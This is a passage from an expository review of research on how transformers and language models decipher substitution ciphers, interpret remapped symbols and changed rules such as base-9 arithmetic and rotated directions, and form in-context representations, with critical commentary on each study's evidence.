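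The probes alone are weak evidence for that comparison. A probe could get the letter counts roughly right by producing letters in their usual English proportions, without deciphering anything. Long strings also have to become correct last, because every letter in them must be right. If each letter independently has a 90% chance of being right, only 43% of eight-letter strings will be correct. The successive readings of whole quotations support the comparison better, though they don't show which clues led to each change.

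An easier version of the task supplies part of the key. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer cipher letters paired with their plain letters and asked for the next plain letter. It did slightly better than a program that looked up earlier pairs and guessed the remaining letters from their frequency. They conclude that the network builds an internal representation of the key, but they did not examine its activations. The network could have achieved most of this result by finding the last occurrence of the same cipher letter and copying the plain letter paired with it.

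Their experiments with the Vigenère cipher show how narrow such a method can be. The cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount taken in order from a repeating list. A network trained on lists of 32 amounts was perfect after 32 examples. It also succeeded on lists of 16, but needed 32 examples instead of 16, and it never did much better than chance on lists of 20. These results would fit a network that had learned to look back exactly 32 places, because a list of 16 also repeats every 32 places and a list of 20 does not.

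### Finding answers without naming the symbols

A model can also reason correctly about symbols without working out what each one stands for. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on facts about groups, which are sets with an operation similar to adding hours on a clock. Each text assigned the symbols afresh. In one of their examples, the model has to complete "pe=" after reading, among other facts,

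pf=p, pp=e, pn=f, ee=n, ae=f.

These facts fit a five-hour clock where p, e, a, n and f stand for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. Then pe is 1 + 2 = 3, which is *a*. The facts fit equally well if the symbols stand for 2, 4, 1, 3 and 0. Then pe is 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 on this clock, again *a*. The text doesn't determine which number each symbol stands for, but the answer is the same either way.

The answer also follows without numbers. In a group, combining *p* with different elements gives different results, so the facts that begin with *p* rule out *p*, *e* and *f* as the answer. The facts with *e* in second place rule out *n* by the same reasoning, which leaves only *a*.

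Todd's team used causal interventions to test whether the model works this way. They searched the final layer for a part of the activation that holds the set of possible answers, and replaced it with the corresponding part from another text. In 99.8% of cases, the model's answer then changed to the one they had calculated. They had trained the search to produce this effect, which makes the high figure less surprising, but a second part of the activation, which holds the answers already ruled out, passed a similar test.

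Much of the model's success came from simpler methods. One attention head copied the answer from an earlier fact that matched the question or had the same two symbols in reverse order. It favoured the copied answer more than 97% of the time, even when that answer was wrong. When the team removed these repeated and reversed facts, the model was still nearly perfect given enough other facts, including on groups that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was only about 60% when it had to chain several facts together.

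## Ordinary language models given enciphered prompts

Networks that train on thousands of ciphers learn that a symbol's meaning can change from one text to the next. An ordinary language model learns that words mostly keep their meanings, because "school" meant much the same thing in every text it trained on. If a prompt replaces "school" with "apple" throughout, the model has to interpret the new usage without any change to its weights. Any adaptation has to happen inside its layers if it answers immediately, but if it can write at length first, it can also try out possible keys and correct its mistakes.

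### Consistent and inconsistent swaps

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer immediately. Each prompt contained several solved examples, such as product reviews labelled positive or negative, then a new, unlabelled one. The prompts gave no instructions and did not mention a cipher. A program swapped a fixed share of the model's vocabulary one for one and left the labels unchanged. In one prompt, "to" always became "Swift", and "sent back to the tailor" became "sc Mil Swift the Inch".

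Accuracy alone is weak evidence of learning, because a model can often guess the tone of a review from the unchanged words. The researchers therefore made a second version of each prompt, which replaced the same words but chose a new random replacement at every occurrence. Only the version with consistent replacements contained a rule to learn, so the difference in accuracy between the two measures how much the model gained from that consistency.

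The team swapped words only with others of similar frequency, because models handle rare words less well. Where possible, they chose examples containing the test case's swapped words, so that the prompt showed those words in use. The table gives percent accuracy with 20 examples, first for the inconsistent swap and then for the consistent one.

| Task (share of vocabulary swapped) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
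|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag: choose one of four endings (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande: choose which of two nouns fills a gap (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

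Consistency helped all four models on both kinds of review, by 3.0 to 7.6 points. Results on the other two tasks were mixed. On HellaSwag, Qwen gained 9.5 points, but Gemma lost half a point, and OLMo barely exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. On WinoGrande, where only a tenth of the vocabulary was swapped and the models had less to recover, no model gained more than 1.8 points and two gained nothing.

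The paper marks most of the gains as statistically significant, but some of its p-values look wrong. It reports a p-value of 0.000 for OLMo's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag. With about a thousand questions and three runs, that gain is about six answers out of 3,000. Even if six answers had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, the test would give a p-value of 0.03. The steady gains on reviews are better evidence than these p-values.

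More examples widened the gap on Amazon reviews for the model with 8 billion parameters, but not for its larger relative:

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1 → 67.8 | 73.1 → 76.5 |
| 20 | 64.7 → 72.3 | 77.7 → 82.0 |
| 50 | 72.5 → 82.6 | 82.0 → 85.7 |

Over all four tasks and six prompt lengths, the average gap was 3.4 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger one. The larger model scored higher with both swaps, so it made better use of the remaining words, but it didn't benefit more from the rule. It had less room to improve on Amazon reviews, but that doesn't explain its average gap of just 2.5 points on HellaSwag, where it scored only about 40%. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model showed similar gaps.

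### What a model can gain without translating

A model could solve the consistent version by undoing the swap and then doing the task as usual. But it could also benefit from consistency without recovering the original words. Suppose "terrible" always becomes "garden", and three reviews containing "garden" are labeled "negative". A new review containing "garden" is probably negative too. This is re-mapping, and the chosen examples made it easier because they shared swapped words with the test case. Re-mapping fails when the swaps are inconsistent, because "garden" stands for a different word each time. Re-mapping alone could therefore produce the gap on reviews.

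It would not help with HellaSwag, where the number of the right ending does not depend on particular words. Consistent swaps help there by preserving word matches between the question and the possible endings, which inconsistent swaps destroy. In one prompt, "piano" became "titled" in both, so a model could detect that some endings mentioned the same object as the question. BERT probably used such matches to compare sentences in shifted English, and the same skill might explain Qwen's large gain.

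A stricter experiment would use one task in the examples and another in the final question. For instance, the examples might label reviews by product type, and the question might ask whether a new review is positive. The model could no longer learn from the labels that "garden" is a bad sign, but it could still answer if it had worked out from context that "garden" means "terrible".

### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

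Fang and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A logit is the score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The model normally computes these scores from its last layer only, by multiplying the activation by its output table U. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer k:

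scores = U a₍ₖ₎,

leaving out a rescaling step. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the rows of the output table are (1, 0) for "school" and (0, 3) for "apple". A middle layer with the activation (2, 0.5) gives "school" a score of 2 and "apple" a score of 1.5. If a later layer changes the activation to (2, 1), "apple" scores 3 and moves ahead of "school".

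For this test the researchers picked 30 common nouns, verbs and adjectives from Amazon reviews and gave each a fixed substitute. They then built prompts from 15 reviews that contained a given word. Just before each occurrence, they applied the lens and calculated

rank of the original word − rank of the substitute,

where rank 1 is the most likely token. If the original ranks 40th and the substitute 15th, the difference is 25. Positive values mean that the model favours the substitute.

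In the deeper layers, the difference was negative at first and became positive as the model saw more occurrences. It showed no clear trend when the replacements were inconsistent. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model "starts to understand the cipher".

However, the lens measured only what the model expected to come next. The text continues with the substitute, so a good predictor should come to expect it, whether or not it translates. It could do so just by expecting words that have already occurred in a prompt to occur again. In the consistent prompts, the substitute had appeared many times and the original never had. The inconsistent prompts don't rule out this explanation, because most of their replacements had not occurred before. A useful control would check whether the substitute also rises in places where the original word would make no sense. If it rises only where "school"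 would fit, the model has at least learned how the new word is used.

To find out whether the model translates "apple" back to "school", researchers would have to examine the activation at "apple" itself. If the model does translate, that activation should come to resemble the one for "school" in a normal prompt, and replacing one with the other should not change the model's answer. Fang's team tried more advanced methods, including Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe its content. Only the logit lens gave a positive result. The failure of the other methods is weak evidence against translation, because they can fail for other reasons.

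### Languages no model has seen

A cipher can also disguise a whole language. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) wanted to study how models learn an unfamiliar language from a dictionary and a few sample translations. Languages absent from a model's training usually also lack the tools and expert speakers needed to judge the results, so they enciphered ten well-documented languages by replacing vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants. Spanish became "Serra", described in the prompt as a newly discovered Romance language. "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") became "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó".

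This approach works only if the model can't decipher Serra and read it as Spanish. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 150 texts in five enciphered languages. They told it to guess the language and the type of cipher, recover the original text and translate it into English. The model consistently guessed English when the language was French, Turkish, Hindi or Telugu. It often recognised Polish but still could not recover the text. In all five languages, its attempts to recover the original scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases match the correct text.

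Its English translations were no better than those it produced without trying to decipher. The table gives average scores on chrF, which compares short strings of letters on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Input | Translate | Decipher, then translate |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 61 | not applicable |
| Enciphered, with word meanings, examples and grammar | 42 | 36 |
| Enciphered, text only | 26 | 23 |

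When the prompt included word meanings, GPT-5.1 often translated these into the language it had guessed and left the cipher itself alone.

The texts probably contained enough information to solve the cipher. About 28 letters of English are enough to determine the key of a simple substitution cipher, and this one has fewer possible keys because it exchanges vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants. Accented letters add some keys, and the solver also has to identify the language, but the test texts were whole paragraphs. Networks trained specifically on ciphers solve English texts of that length almost perfectly. GPT-5.1's method therefore explains its failure better than the cipher does. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that a model with suitable training, instructions and enough text might succeed.

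Language models read familiar ciphers more easily than unfamiliar ones. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) taught a model enciphered French and Latin through written grammar rules. They replaced some letters with pairs of letters because earlier work had shown that models can read simple shift ciphers. A shift of the whole alphabet has only 25 possible keys, and the internet has many examples.

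With dictionaries and sample translations, GPT-5.1 learned to understand some of the new languages, though poorly. An automatic judge gave the worst possible score to 88% of its translations into English and 99% of its translations from English. A nearly complete dictionary raised the quality of translations from enciphered German by more than 10 points on another scale. On multiple-choice questions, the model did best when it first translated the question into English with the same materials and then answered its own translation. It had no additional information, so writing down the translation must have helped.

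### Puzzles in an altered spelling

A model can solve some tasks without undoing the cipher. In a Linguistics Olympiad puzzle, school students receive phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate new phrases. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling of the unfamiliar language in 82 such puzzles, making up to six versions of each. The grammar stayed the same, so the original reasoning still led to the right answer.

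Random letter swaps would have destroyed the patterns that some puzzles rely on. For example, the Turkish ending that means "without" has four forms, -siz, -suz, -süz and -sız, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use. After *e* or *i* it is -siz, and after *o* or *u* it is -suz. Because the rule depends on these vowel pairs, the researchers swapped whole pairs and kept the vowels in each pair together. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved every puzzle in it.

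The best score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to GPT-5's 48% on the respelled ones. A model that had restored the original spelling would have lost nothing. Scores often fell most for widely spoken languages such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian, where some models could answer from what they already knew. Without the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 7% of the harder-to-guess questions right in the original spelling, but only 1% after respelling. In one case it had simply translated a sentence into Welsh. Memorised answers can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell on five puzzles that weren't yet online.

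Unfamiliar spelling can make a puzzle harder in other ways. In a trial with 172 people and six of the easier puzzles, respelling lowered scores by 5.7 percentage points, although few participants are likely to have known the original languages. On the same puzzles, models lost 8.6 points on average. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, lost 5.8 points, about as much as people. Respelling also changes how words split into tokens. To test whether this mattered, Khouja's team fed the letters separately to one multilingual model, and its scores did not improve. But the model had solved fewer than 9% of the puzzles before this change, so the result is weak evidence.

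GPT-5's score of 48% shows that a model can work out a good deal of grammar from a few examples. Because the answers require new combinations of word parts, this is neither input translation nor mere re-mapping. But the skill was unreliable, and GPT-5's score dropped to 29% when the researchers counted only its worst result on each question across the differently spelled versions. Writing out the reasoning helped a lot. On respelled puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with written reasoning and 30% without it, while o3-mini scored 31% with a large reasoning budget and 13% with a small one.

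### Text with nonsense for content words

Models can also recover meaning from altered English by using the parts left unchanged. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of invented words, but its grammar is English, so a reader can tell that "the slithy toves" are things. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, replaced nouns, verbs and other content words in 150 passages with nonsense words. Each word had the same replacement throughout a passage. They kept words such as "the" and "of", along with word endings, numerals and punctuation. One sentence began "At the ghybe of the swuint", and a model correctly translated it as "At the start of the story".

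The researchers measured success by comparing an embedding of each whole original passage with an embedding of GPT-5.1's translation. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. The model restored an extract from *Great Expectations* almost word for word, no doubt because the novel was in its training data. But unpublished student essays averaged 0.61, so familiarity with the text was not essential.

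Although this looks like successful deciphering, the model recovered the general meaning mainly from grammar and its knowledge of the world, with little help from the consistency of the code. Another version of the test replaced every content word with the same word, BLANK, so a model could no longer tell which words were repeated, and no reverse rule could restore the text. The average similarity barely changed.

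In one of the paper's examples, a Gemini model produced a good reconstruction without solving the cipher. The original text described how federal courts blocked a Massachusetts law about labels on hearing aids. From the nonsense version, the model recovered the conflict between state and federal law, but it wrote about labels on cigarettes, which was plausible and consistent with the grammar.

Consistency may still have helped with individual words. GPT-5.1 translated a nonsense word better when it occurred several times in a passage. Such gains could be missing from the similarity scores, because a translation with the right gist and wrong details can get nearly the same mid-range score as one with the wrong gist and some right details.

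Lupyan and Yang report that only reasoning models did this task well. Models trained only to predict text could not do it, and models also trained to follow instructions did it badly if they did not reason in writing.

### Codebreaking in steps

By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models were solving real ciphers that human codebreakers had failed to solve or had shown no interest in. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Some hard ciphers remained unsolved, and there was less related material to draw on for these.

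The best-documented case is a letter of 1809 that told one of Napoleon's generals where French and allied troops stood. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* describes how the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a low-resolution scan and a single prompt. The letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and common letters have several signs each, which hides how often they occur. The model proceeded roughly as follows:

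1. It transcribed the signs from the scan.
2. It searched the web and found a partial key that a historian had published without linking it to this letter. The key explained 33 signs, which made up about a third of the text.
3. It helped to build a computer program that worked out the remaining signs, some of which stood for whole French words.
4. It used the completed key to read and translate the letter.

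Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) reports that this took about six hours of computing, although Church spent a few evenings on the project. Tomokiyo confirmed the solution. Historians also have Napoleon's instructions for the letter, and the deciphered text repeats much of what they say.

A program can solve a simple substitution cipher by starting with a guessed key and improving it. It decodes the text, scores how closely the result resembles the language, swaps two letters in the key and keeps the swap if the score rises. If an English text decodes with "hte" in many places, swapping *h* and *t* produces "the" and raises the score. The program can repeat this thousands of times and doesn't need to understand the text.

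A model that answers immediately has to infer the rule and do the task within the same fixed number of layers. If it writes down a partial solution first, it can process that solution as new input from its first layer onwards, then check and revise it. Using a separate program adds still more steps. The model can also test a key, because a wrong one almost never produces coherent French.

Some ciphers make the advantage especially clear. GPT-6 Astra also solved a German radio message from November 1918 in the ADFGVX cipher, which Hackaday's *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (2026) explains. A grid first turns every letter into a pair of letters, such as AG. The sender writes the pairs in rows under a keyword, sorts the columns by the letters of the keyword, and sends the message column by column. Suppose the pairs are AG XG DD DX XF and the keyword is CANDY:

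| | C | A | N | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | A | G | X | G | D |
| Second row | D | D | X | X | F |

In alphabetical order the columns are A, C, D, N and Y, so the message becomes GD AD GX XX DF. The pair AG is now split, with G first and A third. In a longer message, the two symbols that represent a letter can be far apart. No symbol stands for a letter by itself, so a model can't learn what each symbol means until it has restored the order. The solution revealed the keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, German for "troop movement", and a report on a British ship whose recorded position matches the message.

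These successes don't contradict GPT-5.1's failure with disguised languages. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, and on the Napoleonic letter it also had hours to work, web access, a partial key and a program to search for the rest. Nobody has published a test of both models on the same ciphers with the same tools.

Solving a cipher also doesn't show that a model has adapted internally. Once the model has used a written key to produce the plain French text in its context, it can read that text as it would any other French, but its activations for the original signs may be as uninformative as before. Conversely, a lexinvariant model continues an enciphered text well without ever writing out the key. To compare the two abilities directly, researchers could give one model the same enciphered questions with and without letting it write out its reasoning, then ask new kinds of questions under the same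 cipher. The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close, but its puzzles never required the model to recover the original spelling.

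## Directions, colours and rules that are consistently changed

A distortion can replace familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones, as a cipher does, or keep the symbols and change what they refer to, so that "north" points right or "+" means subtraction. In the second case, the model recognises every symbol, but some of what it has learned about them is now wrong. If the change follows one rule, much of the old knowledge stays useful. For example, south is still opposite north when north points right.

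### Rotated compass directions and colours

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) used such changes to test whether language models capture how concepts relate to one another. They represented a direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so that a 1 in the middle of the top row meant "north", and a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The prompt contained grids or number lists with their names, and the model had to name a new one.

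For the rotated worlds, the researchers turned all the directions by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If the examples label a 1 on the right as "north" and a 1 at the bottom as "east", the directions have moved a quarter turn clockwise. A 1 on the left must then be "south" and a 1 at the top must be "west", even if neither word has appeared in the prompt. A model cannot have memorised these answers, because they contradict ordinary maps, but it can work them out from the relations among the four words. The researchers also rotated the colours as points in a three-dimensional space, which leaves the distance between any two colours unchanged.

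In the random worlds, the names were assigned by chance, so a model shown an example of "north" can still only guess at "south". A model that has only memorised the usual layout should therefore fail in both kinds of altered world, while a model that uses the relations should fail only in the random ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for names that the examples left out.

| Parameters | Directions: normal | Directions: rotated | Directions: random | Colours: normal | Colours: rotated | Colours: random |
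|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 11 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 355 million | 10 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 774 million | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 30 | 29 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

Picking one of the eight directions at random would be right 13% of the time, and only GPT-3 did clearly better. Rotation hardly affected its scores, but random names reduced them sharply. The gap was wider when any of its three most likely answers could count, with GPT-3 scoring 60% for normal directions, 61% for rotated ones and 9% for random ones. The four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, often gave answers outside the right category. The smallest named something from the right category only 53% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-3. No model between 1.5 and 175 billion parameters was tested, so we can't tell at what size the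 ability appears.

The colour scores should be read with some caution because an answer that gave only part of a colour's name counted as correct. The examples always included the six primary and secondary colours, so a model could get "navy blue" right by repeating "blue", the name of the closest colour it had seen. This shortcut requires only comparing numbers, yet it works in a rotated world and fails in a random one. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring an exact match lowered the scores but did not change the trends, and copying cannot produce a full name that is missing from the prompt. GPT-3 therefore used relations among the words, although it was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

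### Familiar tasks under a stated new rule

GPT-3 had to infer the change from examples. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead stated the new rule in the prompt. They took 11 kinds of task that models did well and changed one condition in each, keeping the difficulty as similar as they could. A model with a general method for addition, for instance, should add almost as well in base 9 as in base 10.

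Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 35:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and 3 left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 3 + 1 makes 6.

In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, whereas ordinary base-10 addition gives 62. The base-9 numbers 27 and 35 equal 2 · 9 + 7 = 25 and 3 · 9 + 5 = 32 in base 10. Their sum is 57, or 6 · 9 + 3, which is written as 63 in base 9.

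A model might fail such a sum just because it ignored the instruction, so Wu's team added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9. For drawings, they asked the model to add a line at the top of the picture, and the line should turn along with the object. A model that passes the check but fails the task has probably understood the instruction, though it may be unable to apply it over several steps.

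These are GPT-4's scores, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Normal rule | Changed rule | Check under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program does, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Placing three objects, with north and south swapped | 98 | 71 | 100 |
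| Placing three objects, with all directions turned by 180 degrees | 98 | 9 | 100 |
| Writing code that draws an object, turned by 180 degrees | 86 | 52 | 87 |

GPT-4 could name the new directions perfectly but still put the objects in the wrong places. In the drawings, it sometimes turned the line but left the house upright. Its score fell from 76% to 63% even on objects with no right way up, which did not need turning to count as correct.

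Performance depended heavily on how common a rule was. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8, which programmers use, but only 39% in base 9, although the sums are about equally hard. Swapping north and south did less harm than the other changes of direction, possibly because some plotting programs count downwards from the top of the picture. Some of the success under "changed" rules may therefore come from models having seen those rules in training.

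The small effect of rotation on GPT-3 does not necessarily contradict GPT-4's large losses. GPT-3 named only 30% of the missing directions in the normal world, so it had little memorised skill to lose. It also had examples to learn from, which helped GPT-4 in arithmetic. Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10.

### Reasoning models and changed rules

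GPT-4 is now long out of date, and reasoning models do much better on similar tasks. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests nine changes to arithmetic, such as adding a constant to every result or giving "+" the meaning of "×". One rule swaps two digits. If 1 and 2 are swapped, "123+10" means 213 + 20 = 233, which the model should write as 133. This is also the ordinary answer, and because of such coincidences, a model that ignores the new rules still scores about 20%.

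GPT-5 scored 83.7% when the prompt stated the rule, 87.2% when it contained 512 examples and no rule, and 96.4% with both. The older GPT-4o-mini depended much more on being told the rule, scoring 71.4%, 47.2% and 76.9% in the same three conditions. Specialised training in ordinary mathematics seems to make it harder for a model to infer a new rule. After 64 examples, a general model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.7%, while the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, no better than if it had ignored the examples.

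When a rule changes, a model has to learn the new meaning and suppress the old one, and either can cause trouble. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these two difficulties in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models short programs in a simplified form of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so "+" subtracted and "<" meant "greater than", and the model had to follow the supplied rules despite its old habits. In another, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar symbols, so the model still had to follow the supplied rules but had no old habits to suppress.

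| Model | Normal symbols | New symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 93 | 72 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 56 | 3 |

Every model except Gemini did worse with exchanged meanings than with symbols it had hardly ever seen. Most models could match the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the rules, but the old meanings evidently interfered. Reasoning in writing did not by itself prevent this. It raised Llama's accuracy on normal programs from 29% to 75% but left its accuracy on exchanged meanings at 3% to 4%. The wording of the rules also affected accuracy, with QwQ's falling from 71% to 7% when a second notation broke each operation into smaller steps.

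Gemini's success did not extend to very long programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with normal symbols, 49% with new symbols and 26% when the symbols' meanings were exchanged. Length explains part of the decline, but the old meanings lowered its score more than they did on short programs.

Smaller models still have trouble in more recent tests. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter coding model tested with new symbols scored 78% on programs that people had written, but only 23% on another set. Such models can often apply an unusual rule, but not reliably. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model three-digit sums in base 7. It solved 8% of them at the first attempt and 98%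 at least once in 32 attempts. The strongest models in all these tests date from 2025, so their remaining errors are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Training on correct and incorrect answers

In the tests so far, a model learned the usual rule before a different one appeared in its prompt. If both rules are in the training data from the start, neither has the advantage of coming first. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in the other all errors in problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

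An obvious way to look for a preference is to check whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. This is misleading when a problem has many possible errors. Suppose there are ten. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives 50% to the correct answer and, if it hasn't memorised which error occurred, 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model favours correct answers no more than incorrect ones. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

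share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct answer | Random errors: share of the correct answer | One false rule: share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
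| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models preferred correct answers to random errors, and only modestly. Small models also assign probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. In a second collection of problems, models with at least 12 million parameters showed the preference, which reached 59.4%.

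Models of every size showed no preference between correct answers and answers that followed one false rule. They favoured the correct answer in slightly under 50% of comparisons, mainly because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also stayed within about a percentage point of 50%. Krestnikov found the same lack of preference with ordinary prose, after mixing Wikipedia paragraphs with altered ones in which, for example, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models favoured the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

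Compression offers a natural explanation. A model that gives a text the probability p can, in principle, store it in −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is also learning to compress it. Correct answers compress well because a few rules of arithmetic generate all of them. Answers that follow a false rule, such as "add 3 to every product", compress just as well. Random errors compress poorly. If each problem has 16 equally likely errors, recording which one occurred takes 4 bits per problem, or 20,000 bits for 5,000 problems. On this account, training favours regular answers, so correct answers have an advantage only when the errors are irregular.

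The evidence for this explanation is weak, however. Even an ideal predictor would give correct answers 50%, since they make up half of the data, so compression doesn't directly explain why the share rose to 59%. Krestnikov also tested the idea by making a false rule longer. The rule changed a product a · b to

a · b + T[|a| mod L],

where T is a table of L different amounts to add. If models resist rules that are harder to compress, the share of correct answers should rise with L. With 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov accordingly treats compression as the motivation for the study and not as an established mechanism.

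The first of those results is also an exception to the main finding. A table with one entry adds the same amount every time, so it is a single coherent false rule, yet the correct answers received more than half of the probability. The reason may be that this rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, but nobody has shown this.

Random errors in training data reduce accuracy less than a false rule does, even if the model has no preference for the truth. When a model outputs its most likely answer, random errors are less likely to prevail because their probability is spread across different wrong answers, while a false rule concentrates it on one. After training with random errors, the largest of the small models solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% after training with a false rule.

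Consistency lets a model learn a structure and extend it to new cases, as GPT-3 did when it named directions in a rotated world. But a false rule can be as consistent as the correct one and give just as definite an answer to every new problem, so a model that has only the text needs some other reason to choose between them. It can favour the more frequent rule, whether or not that rule is true. When 60% of the answers in Krestnikov's data followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%.

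## Words given new relations within a single prompt

A prompt can give familiar words new relations to one another, whereas rotating a compass preserves the relations among the four directions. Suppose someone assigns each word to one place on a hidden map, then writes a text that repeatedly puts words from neighbouring places next to each other, such as "apple" next to "bird" and "bird" next to "milk". A model could continue the text by working out the map, or just by remembering which words have followed which. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which of these happens, mostly based on experiments with one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

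### A walk over a hidden grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program then moved randomly around the grid, one square up, down, left or right at a time, and recorded each word it reached. The model received only this list of words. Any grid neighbour of the last word could come next, so the team measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to those neighbours. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score just under 20%.

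The activation for "apple" differs from one occurrence to the next, so the researchers averaged each word's activations at a chosen layer over the last 50 words of the text. This gave a single list of numbers per word. They then plotted the 16 averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A point's positions along the first two directions, or components, become its coordinates in the plot. For example, the points (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0.1) and (4, 4, 0) differ almost entirely along one diagonal, so the plot shows three points very nearly in a row.

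Because such drawings can mislead, the team also measured how similar neighbouring words had become. The Dirichlet energy is

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

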